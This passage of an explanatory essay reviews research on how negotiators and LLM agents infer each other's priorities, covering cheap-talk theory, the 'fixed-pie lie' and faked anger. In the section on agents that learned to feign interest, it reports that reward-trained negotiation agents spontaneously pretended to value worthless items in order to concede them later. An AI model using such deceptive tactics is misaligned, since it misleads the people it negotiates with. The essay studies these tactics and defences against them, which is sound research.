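The correlation is better evidence, because a constant guess can't produce one. A correlation of 0.69 means the guesses account for about 48% of the variation in the true scores. But much of this could come from distinguishing deal-breakers from near-indifference, which is much easier than distinguishing a 6 from an 8.

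### Did the strongest preferences prevail?

Do and colleagues compared MIND with a standard debate between agents over 201 cases:

| Measure | Standard debate | MIND |
|---|---|---|
| Cases settled by vote | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Strongest preference prevailed, in cases settled by vote | 26.5% | 34.7% |
| Total satisfaction, weighted by score | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Fairness index | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| Individual preferences kept | 25.8% | 23.9% |

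With MIND, the travellers kept slightly fewer of their preferences, but the ones they kept had scores about a fifth higher on average, which is logrolling of a sort. The fairness index, which is 1 when everybody is equally satisfied, hardly changed. In a group of two, a value of 0.68 would mean that one traveller was about five times as satisfied as the other.

The second row of the table is less impressive once we include the cases decided by the fallback rule, under which the strongest preference automatically wins. The standard debate needed this rule more often, and adding those cases gives about 39% for both methods. The paper also reports a "High-w Hit" rate of 35.1% for MIND, about a fifth higher than for the standard debate, but doesn't define the measure. If that rate covers all the cases, the fallback must often have failed to select the strongest preference.

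The prompts also require a "warm" or "neutral" agent to yield if others sound "strict" or "firm". A proposer facing a dissenting majority must usually change the proposal. The agents in the standard debate had no such rules, and their prompts didn't specify how firmly to defend each item. So the improvement may come as much from following these rules as from reading intensity. To separate the two, one could test the agents after removing either score guessing or tone variation. Do and colleagues describe how both versions behave but give no figures for them.

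Total satisfaction also treats one traveller's 9 as equal to another's. The researchers settled that comparison by putting everyone on the same scale, but a real traveller who rated everything 9 would get their way in most disagreements.

### Conversations without the code

A harder test would let speakers choose their own words. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes simulated decision-makers who have a hidden table of utilities and must express it as a person would. One of them might say "I'm worried about what this means for our after-school programs" without naming a number. Two speakers with the same preference may give different reasons, so a listener can't rely on a fixed list of words.

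Human speakers would be better still. *PieArena* (2026) describes exercises in which students negotiated with language models, including a hiring negotiation over several issues. *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a design in which a program bargains with a person over weighted issues and responds to verbal and non-verbal feedback. Such exercises would test inference if the researchers assigned each person's issue weights and compared them with the program's estimates.

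Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Mind or Message?*, with language models on both sides. In 160 negotiations over a job offer or a supplier contract, each side had its own weights for five issues, and each side's weights added up to 100 points. The researchers gave the finished transcripts to a model and asked it for one side's priority order and numerical weights, without giving it a table matching words to weights.

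The model named the top priority correctly in 51.2% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. It ranked about three quarters of issue pairs in the right order. Its confidence was almost useless for judging accuracy, averaging 0.54 when the top priority was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

Li and colleagues also rewrote one side's messages in an assertive or an accommodating tone, keeping the offers and claims the same. The model identified the top priority slightly more often from the assertive version (52.5%) than from the accommodating one (47.2%). The rewriting changed the tone about every issue, so this small effect doesn't show that tone is unimportant. A better test of intensity would strengthen the wording about one issue and see whether that issue's estimated weight rises.

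The reader's own interests had a larger effect. From the same transcripts, the reader identified the speaker's top priority in 66.6% of cases when its own weights matched the speaker's, and in 51.6% when they were the opposite. The estimated weights also shifted. This resembles the fixed-pie assumption in people. All the readings came from a single model, so other models may be less prone to this error.

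The negotiators reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but the average deal left 20.5% of the possible joint value unclaimed. A random deal acceptable to both sides would have left 24.1%. Pairs who understood each other's priorities better than average left only slightly less unclaimed than the rest, 20.0% compared with 21.3%. The researchers didn't control how well the pairs understood each other, so this difference doesn't establish what effect better understanding would have.

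### Knowing the other side's priorities

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do with such knowledge by giving it to them directly. Language models negotiated the purchase of a car over ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty. The terms had random weights, and each condition had 100 negotiations. Informed agents received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into "critical", "important" and "flexible", without the weights. The prompt also advised them to use the other side's critical items as leverage.

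Scores run from 0 for walking away to 1 for a party's ideal deal:

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Joint score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the joint score by only 0.052. Informing just the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, while the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error and may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited. The experiment used Qwen3-235B. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated it with DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again helped the buyer (by 0.070) but not the seller.

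The failed negotiations make informing only the seller look worse. Walking away was worth only as much as a party's worst possible contract, so nearly every failure was a loss for both sides. If the table's scores cover only completed deals, as in the study's other experiment, counting failures as zero would lower the joint score from 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller is informed.

The agents did take in the information. The researchers used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, more than 70% of the informed buyers' stated beliefs matched one of the seller's five strongest preferences, including its direction. One buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, and cared little about the trade-in value. But the prompt had just listed these preferences,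 so the matches show that the agents could repeat and apply a list. The uninformed agents provide better evidence of inference from conversation, and they did better than chance.

Sellers mostly used what they knew to please the buyer. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a better price in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 on average from deals in which the buyer had given way. Perhaps the sellers were so accommodating because the language models playing them had been trained to be helpful assistants.

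Cosentino and colleagues also measured whether an agent gained on its own top priorities in the same turn as it made a concession. Agents usually gained nothing or lost a little. This measure is harsh because a concession on price is a loss for a seller whose top priority is price, and the buyer may concede something in return in the next turn. The final deals are more convincing evidence that sellers gave things away.

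### Opening prices and trade plans

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price either side proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. Cosentino and colleagues take this as a sign of anchoring, in which the first number pulls later offers towards it.

The relationship with the weights may be weak for a simpler reason. The prompts describe even an agent's own preferences with the three labels, not numbers, so two buyers who care about price to different degrees can receive identical instructions and would have little reason to bargain differently. Researchers could measure anchoring itself by assigning the opening price at random and checking how closely the final price follows it.

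The researchers then tried to make the agents trade more deliberately. Before each offer, an agent had to fill in a template with one thing to concede, one thing to demand in return, and a package combining them. For informed agents, the joint score was almost unchanged, at 1.159 with the template and 1.165 without it, and deals came no closer to efficiency. Negotiations failed 20% of the time with the template and 13% without it. That increase could easily be due to chance, since the same setup with uninformed agents and no template failed 13% of the time in one experiment and 5% in the other.

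In one exchange, two sensible plans conflict. The buyer offers a 15% down payment if the seller will allow $7,000 for the old car. The seller offers accessories in reply, but wants the trade-in value back at $5,000. Each proposal contains a concession and a demand, but the seller rejects the trade-in value that the buyer wanted in exchange for the down payment.

### Coarse labels or weak strategy?

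The agents may have traded badly because the labels gave them too little information. Cosentino and colleagues use weights that add up to one, and label an issue critical if its weight is above 0.6 and important if it is above 0.3. In the campsite example, food would be critical for the intense Ben, and water and firewood flexible. For the mild Ben, food and water would be important and firewood flexible. A mediator could still use these labels to tell the two Bens apart, which a ranking doesn't allow.

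But someone with weights of 8, 3 and 1 would have the same labels as the intense Ben, whose weights are 10, 1 and 1. That person would give up a package of food for three of water, and the intense Ben wouldn't. An agent with only the labels can't tell whether to propose this trade. The car agents had even less information, because the prompts didn't tell them the cut-offs.

Still, coarse labels can't explain why sellers gave buyers their preferred model for nothing. A seller who knows that the buyer regards the model as critical should at least ask for something the buyer regards as flexible in return. The labels also helped somewhat. In the experiment with the template, informing both sides but giving them no template reduced the average distance from the nearest efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053, a difference well beyond chance. Weak strategy therefore seems to explain more of the failure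 than coarse labels do, although exact weights might have helped too.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying both the information agents get and the method of choosing offers. Some agents would get the labels for both sides, and others would get the exact weights. The language model would choose its own offers in half of the negotiations, and a conventional program would calculate them in the other half. The labels would be the main problem if the language model improved greatly when it got the weights, but not if the program did almost as well with labels as with weights.

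Parts of this experiment have already been done. *ASTRA* (2025) presents an agent that calculates its offers with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination under constraints. The agent outperformed other agents against a variety of partners, which suggests that calculation can make up for some of a model's weakness in choosing offers.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much language models knew about a simulated counterpart when bargaining with it over a single price. The counterpart had a hidden limit, degree of urgency and bargaining style. Some models had to infer these from its offers and messages, some received the correct probabilities, and some were told the actual values. The researchers compared each result with that of a near-optimal strategy.

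Receiving the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, but receiving the other side's actual price limit closed all of it. For the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, even the actual limit closed only 2%. A strong model may therefore be able to use definite facts about the other side but not uncertain ones, and coarse labels leave a good deal of uncertainty. By analogy, exact weights might help a strong model more than Cosentino's results suggest. The analogy is loose, though, because one hidden price limit is much easier to use than ten weights.

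All 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages reflected its true bargaining style than when the messages revealed little, with losses of about 1% to 6% of the value available in the bargain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to models conceding too much to a warm counterpart and responding badly to a pushy one. A model that reads tone correctly can therefore still earn less because of how it reacts.

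Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents lack the skill of coordinating concessions over several turns, but that may be only part of the problem. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both what agents value and how reliably they choose accordingly. It reports that agents' choices still fall short of the best play for their intended preferences in the final round, when there are no later turns to plan for.

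The weakness may also be specific to certain models and tasks. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 both date from 2025. In the simulated supply-chain contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), flagship models lost only 1.1% of the best possible joint value and always reached agreement.

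## Evidence on lying: exaggerated needs and feigned interest

In Do and colleagues' simulations, a traveller sounded strict only when its score was high, because the prompts required it. A real camper can say "badly" whenever it helps. Suppose Ana and Ben have divided everything when another package of food turns up, and a mediator promises it to whoever sounds more in need. The package is worth 5 points to Ben if his preference is mild and 10 if it is intense. Exaggerating carries no penalty, so Ben will say he badly needs the food in either case, and so will Ana. If the mediator thought there was an even chance that Ben's preference was intense, his claim gives no reason to change that estimate.

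Now suppose the mediator is choosing between two complete deals. If Ben says he badly needs food, he gets the trade, with all the food and nothing else. Otherwise he gets the mixed split. The intense Ben will say it, because the trade gives him 30 points instead of 14, but the mild Ben won't, because he would get 15 instead of 19. The mediator can now tell from the same words which Ben is speaking, because lying would leave Ben with a worse deal.

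Economists use the term "cheap talk" for talk that doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that it affects what listeners do, so speakers whose interests are close enough to their listeners' will hurt themselves by misleading them. They disagree both with economists who dismiss cheap talk as worthless and with those who expect it to lead people to efficient outcomes.

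### How much exaggeration talk can survive

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies speakers who share some but not all of the listener's interests. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a simple version. In it, Ben's need for food is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only Ben knows it. Ana wants to give him an amount that matches his need, but he wants b more than that. Both know b.

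Exact numbers are useless here because if Ana believed them, Ben would add b to his true need, and if she subtracted b, he would add it twice. But vague words can work. Suppose b is 0.1 and Ben can say only "a little" or "a lot". Ana takes "a little" to mean a need below 0.3 and "a lot" to mean a need above it, and she gives him the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. If Ben's need is 0.25, he wants 0.35. He truthfully says "a little", because that leaves him 0.2 short, while "a lot" would give him 0.3 too much.

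The dividing line c has to be where Ben is indifferent between the two answers, so the amount he wants there, c + b, must be halfway between what they would get him:

c + b = ½ · [c/2 + (c + 1)/2], which gives c = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the line is at 0.3. With b at 0.25, it is at zero, so Ben always says "a lot" and Ana learns nothing. With b at 0.05, his message can distinguish three levels. Crawford and Sobel proved that in this kind of model, a speaker's message always places them in one of a limited number of ranges, and that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in one of the proofs but confirmed the theorem.

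In this example, "a little" narrows Ana's estimate of Ben's need to a range 0.3 wide, while "a lot" narrows it only to a range 0.7 wide. The modest claim is more precise, which fits the idea that people have less reason to falsely claim they can do without something. Either way, Ana learns only roughly how much Ben needs.

It is also always possible that listeners ignore everything and speakers therefore don't bother to be truthful. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when nobody has a reason to lie. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They also note that people lie less than the theory predicts, so the model probably understates how reliable talk is.

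If the two sides' interests are completely opposed, a listener can't benefit from anything the other side says. A negotiator who wrongly assumes a fixed pie therefore has a reason to disbelieve even the statements that would correct the mistake.

### Why comparisons are easier to believe

*Cheap talk comparisons in multi-issue bargaining* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2003) shows that a speaker can be believed about which issue matters more, even when both sides want more of everything, as Ana and Ben do, and so seem to have little reason to be honest. In the paper's example, Country A offers Country B some land in each of two border regions, and B can only accept or refuse. A wants to give up as little land as possible, and only B knows how much it values each region.

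If B can answer the two offers separately, it won't honestly name the region it prefers, because A would then expect B to settle for less land there and would offer less. If the offers form a single package, A wants to make the package attractive while giving up little land in total, so it offers land in the region B values more, and B gains by telling the truth. B also can't exaggerate the importance of both regions at once, because saying that one matters more implies that the other matters less.

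| Arrangement | Share offered of B's preferred region | Share offered of the other region | Chance of agreement on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate offers | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| One package, no talk | 56% | 56% | 61% |
| One package, after B names its preferred region | 92% | 0% | 70% |

(Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the last figure as 72.4%, but the offer and payoffs in their example imply 70.3%.) Both countries do best in the last arrangement.

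B reveals only its priority order, and Chakraborty and Harbaugh do not settle whether it could credibly reveal more. A listener therefore has more reason to believe a ranking than a claim of strong preference, unless that claim leads to a deal that only a party with strong preferences would want.

Both cases depend on negotiating the issues together. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), beneficial agreements depended critically on whether people could make deals on bundles of issues. A mediator who settles the issues one at a time rules out trades across issues and gives the parties more reason to lie.

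### Reputation, proof and cost

A negotiator has more to lose by lying when the same people will deal with each other again. Suppose Ben only mildly wants the spare package and gains 5 points by exaggerating his need for it. If Ana then sees him throwing food away and refuses three later swaps that were each worth 2 points to him, he loses 6 points, more than he gained. This protects Ana only if she can find out that he exaggerated.

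Some claims can be proved. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. If campers could show a doctor's letter, those with a serious condition would show one, and those without one would look less needy. But a letter about arthritis doesn't show how many packages of water a package of firewood is worth to the camper. People can also mislead with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. Ben can truthfully say that his group finished its bread yesterday without mentioning the sack of rice in his car.

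Talk can also stay informative if a claim has a drawback for the person making it. In data on millions of online bargaining interactions, items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Some sellers apparently use a round price to show that they would take less for a quick sale. A patient seller has no reason to imitate them, because doing so would bring in lower offers.

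### Pretending to disagree

Suppose a car buyer and a seller both want delivery in June, but only the seller knows this. The seller can pretend to prefer August, then agree to June in return for a higher price, so the buyer pays extra for a date the seller wanted anyway.

O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants misrepresented a shared interest in 28% of simulated negotiations. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the other side offered it, so that it looked like a concession. Participants who cared mainly about their own outcomes used the tactic more often, and it was less common when both sides had realised that they wanted the same thing.

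The tactic led to favourable outcomes, but the best predictor of these was how much the negotiators aimed for, so ambition may explain part of the gain. The task gave people a shared interest to lie about, so 28% is a poor guide to how often negotiators lie in general.

This lie leads an observer to misidentify the seller's preferred option. The reluctant concession also makes the delivery date seem to have substantial weight for the seller.

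### Lying about priorities and still seeming fair

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out how a negotiator can lie about the order of their priorities without appearing greedy. The liar looks for the false ranking that leads to the best deal under their true ranking, provided the deal also looks efficient and equal to someone who believes the false ranking.

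For example, Ana and Ben are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple. The fruits are worth 3, 2 and 1 points to Ana and 1, 2 and 3 to Ben. If both are honest, Ana takes the pear, Ben takes the apple and they cut the banana in half, for 4 points each. But suppose Ben tells her his ranking first, and Ana falsely says hers is the same. She lets him have the apple as if it were a concession, and keeps the banana and the pear. Each of them now seems to have 3 points, but Ana really has 5.

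A negotiator can lie by claiming to have the same ranking of issues as the other side. Gratch and colleagues call this the fixed-pie lie, because it confirms many negotiators' assumption that both sides have the same priorities. It is the best possible lie when the liar knows the other side's ranking and there is an equal amount of every issue to divide. If the issues are divisible, the victim always gets half of their own maximum, the same as if the two had split every issue evenly. The researchers compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five issues, and the liar never did worse by lying.

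In practice, the liar has to learn the other side's ranking by asking, and people expect to hear the liar's preferences in return. An agent can answer "me too" each time, but this is risky early on, because a liar who claims to love apples may then learn that the other side dislikes them and get stuck with the apples. In simulations with up to ten questions, the fixed-pie lie did best once the agent knew the whole ranking, but honesty earned more at some points when the agent knew only part of it.

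Seventy-five people recruited online then read a dialogue about dividing fruit and imagined that they were one of the negotiators. The final offer was the same for everyone. Only what the other side had revealed about its own preferences varied:

| What the other side revealed | Accepted the offer | Fairness, 1 to 5 | Trust, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false ranking, copied from the reader's | 88% | 3.73 | 3.15 |
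| Its true ranking | 58% | 2.81 | 3.04 |
| Nothing | 56% | 3.04 | 3.19 |

Only about 26 people read each version, so the gap between 88% and 58% comes to eight people. The gap is statistically significant, but the readers had nothing at stake and couldn't make a counteroffer. People turned down the honest negotiator because they could see it keeping most of the gain. They might have accepted an honest one that offered to share it, so the result doesn't show that honesty fails.

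Gratch and colleagues considered only lies about rankings. They point out that a negotiator who could also lie about amounts might claim to get little out of everything and therefore to need a larger share. A mediator comparing two people's needs has to worry about this exaggeration, which a ranking would not reveal.

### Agents that learned to feign interest

Programs can learn to feign interest without being told to. Lewis and colleagues first trained agents to imitate the human players in DealOrNoDeal, then had them practise against another agent and rewarded them for the points they scored. Some agents feigned interest in an item worth nothing to them and later conceded it as a compromise. An agent that valued only the hats might insist on the book too, then give up the book and keep the hats. Lewis and colleagues give examples but don't say how common the tactic was.

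An observer who counted requests would wrongly conclude that the agent values the book highly. One who tracked which items the agent gave up would eventually infer correctly how little the agent values it, but by then the other player would already have made a concession for the book.

Two studies with newer language models, by Do and colleagues and by Konishi and colleagues, assume that speakers are honest, so neither can show how well a model would perform against an agent that copies its priorities.

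### Faked anger and hidden anger

The buyer's and the recruit's anger in Pietroni's experiments did not reflect real preferences, but it still changed what people believed about the two negotiators' priorities. Faked anger about a single issue can therefore mislead people who think it is real.

In three other experiments, people knew when the emotion was fake. British adults imagined negotiating a pay rise, as the employee in one experiment (144 people) and as the supervisor in the other two (176 and 180 people). They learned both what the other person felt and what that person claimed to feel. In the last experiment, a video showed the feelings in a thought bubble.

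Anger that people knew to be fake still had some effect. Employees asked for less when a happy supervisor claimed to be angry than when the supervisor admitted to being happy. In one of the two experiments with supervisors, employees who claimed to be angry got higher offers whether or not they were angry. In the other, the claim helped only those who really were angry. In all three experiments, people made concessions to a counterpart who was really angry, even when the counterpart tried to hide it.

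Happy employees who claimed to be angry negotiated about as much pay as angry employees who claimed to be happy. But supervisors thought the employees who hid their anger had made more of a sacrifice, and were more willing to give them a year-end bonus later. Earlier research also found that people trust a negotiator less and demand more when they know the negotiator is exaggerating anger. Faking anger may therefore do more harm in a long relationship than in a single deal.

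These experiments involved only one issue, so they measure what people concede, not what they infer about priorities. Negotiators also don't normally see a thought bubble.

### Testing words with offers

The simplest defence is to check whether a party's offers match its statements. This catches a camper who claims to need food most while repeatedly asking for firewood, but it misses Ana's fixed-pie lie, because someone who really had the ranking she claimed could have proposed the same deal.

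Ben has to make an offer that assumes Ana told the truth. Gratch and colleagues suggest proposing the reverse deal, in which Ana gets the apple and Ben gets the banana and the pear. If she had told the truth, both deals would be worth 3 points to her. Because she lied, she would drop from 5 points to 1, so she has to accept a bad deal or contradict her claim. Ben gets 3 points from either deal, so he risks nothing by making the offer.

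The mediator's trade tests an exaggerated need in the same way, because if Ben's need were mild, he would lose by accepting it. But people can refuse a test for other reasons, and a liar can usually come up with one. Someone also has to think of the test, and the readers who accepted the fixed-pie lie apparently saw nothing wrong with the offer.

### Discounting unreliable talk

Konishi and colleagues suggest giving statements a reliability parameter, which would reduce their influence when they conflict with the party's offers or the rest of the dialogue. They haven't built it. One simple version would mix their rule for honest statements with pure noise:

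P(statement in favour of x) = r · wₓ + (1 − r) · 1/M

Here r is the reliability, and wₓ and M are again the weight of issue x and the number of issues. In the earlier example, where food had a weight of either 0.5 or 0.8, one statement in favour of food raised the probability of the higher weight to 0.62. With three issues and an r of 0.5, the same statement raises it only to 0.58, and with an r of 0 the probability doesn't change.

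But a negotiator could overcome this discount by repeating the claim. With r at one half, ten such statements would still raise the probability to 0.96. It makes more sense to apply the doubt to the speaker than to each statement separately. Suppose there is an even chance that the speaker is a bluffer who argues for food every time, whatever the weights. One statement then raises the probability to 0.55, but after ten it is only 0.53, because ten in a row are much more typical of a bluffer than of an honest person, who would probably have mentioned water by then.

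Both versions limit the errors caused by empty talk. However, a careful liar whose offers match their false statements would still get a high reliability, and an honest camper who gives up food out of pity would get a low one.

### A fixed budget of points

If Ben has 100 points to distribute, as in Adjusted Winner, he can't claim that everything is essential. Every point he puts on food is one he can't put on water, so he has to compare the two.

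The intense Ben can still gain by lying, surprisingly by understating how much he wants the food. When both report their points honestly, he and Ana end up with 24 points each on the original campsite scale. If he knows that Ana has put about 42 points on food, 33 on water and 25 on firewood, he can put down 50, 28 and 22 instead of his true 83, 8 and 8 and still win the food. But he now seems to be behind, so he keeps all the food and gets some firewood as compensation. He ends up with 30.5 points and Ana with 19.4.

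This works only if he knows roughly what Ana has put down. If he guesses wrong and puts 40 on food and 30 on each of the others, Ana wins the food and has to give him only part of it, so his score falls to 19.5. The budget therefore works best when neither side knows the other's priorities, though it still doesn't help decide who is needier.

### A mediator who hears each side alone

A mediator who speaks to Ana and Ben separately can find a trade without telling either of them the other's weights, so they have less reason to fear that honesty will be used against them. Private talks also make the fixed-pie lie harder, because Ana doesn't hear Ben's ranking and would have to guess it to copy it.

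Ben may still exaggerate to the mediator. Wolitzky describes how a trusted mediator can reduce the temptation by sometimes passing on the same vague message whatever the speaker says. The listener learns less from each message, but the speaker has less to gain by lying. In the example of Ben's need for food, a single direct statement becomes useless once he wants 0.25 more than Ana thinks right, but a mediator can still convey something useful until the gap reaches 0.5. If the gap is below 0.125, Ana and Ben can do just as well without a mediator by talking in several rounds. All this assumes that the mediator follows the rule and that both sides believe the mediator does.

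Privacy can also make people less honest. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons show that a second listener may either keep a speaker honest with the first or make what the speaker tells the first less credible. Ben wants Ana to think he is desperate for food so that she will give him more. If the owner of the campsite shop is also listening, Ben has a reason not to sound desperate, because the owner might raise the price. With both listening, he may do best to tell the truth. A mediator who talks to Ben alone removes that reason not to exaggerate.
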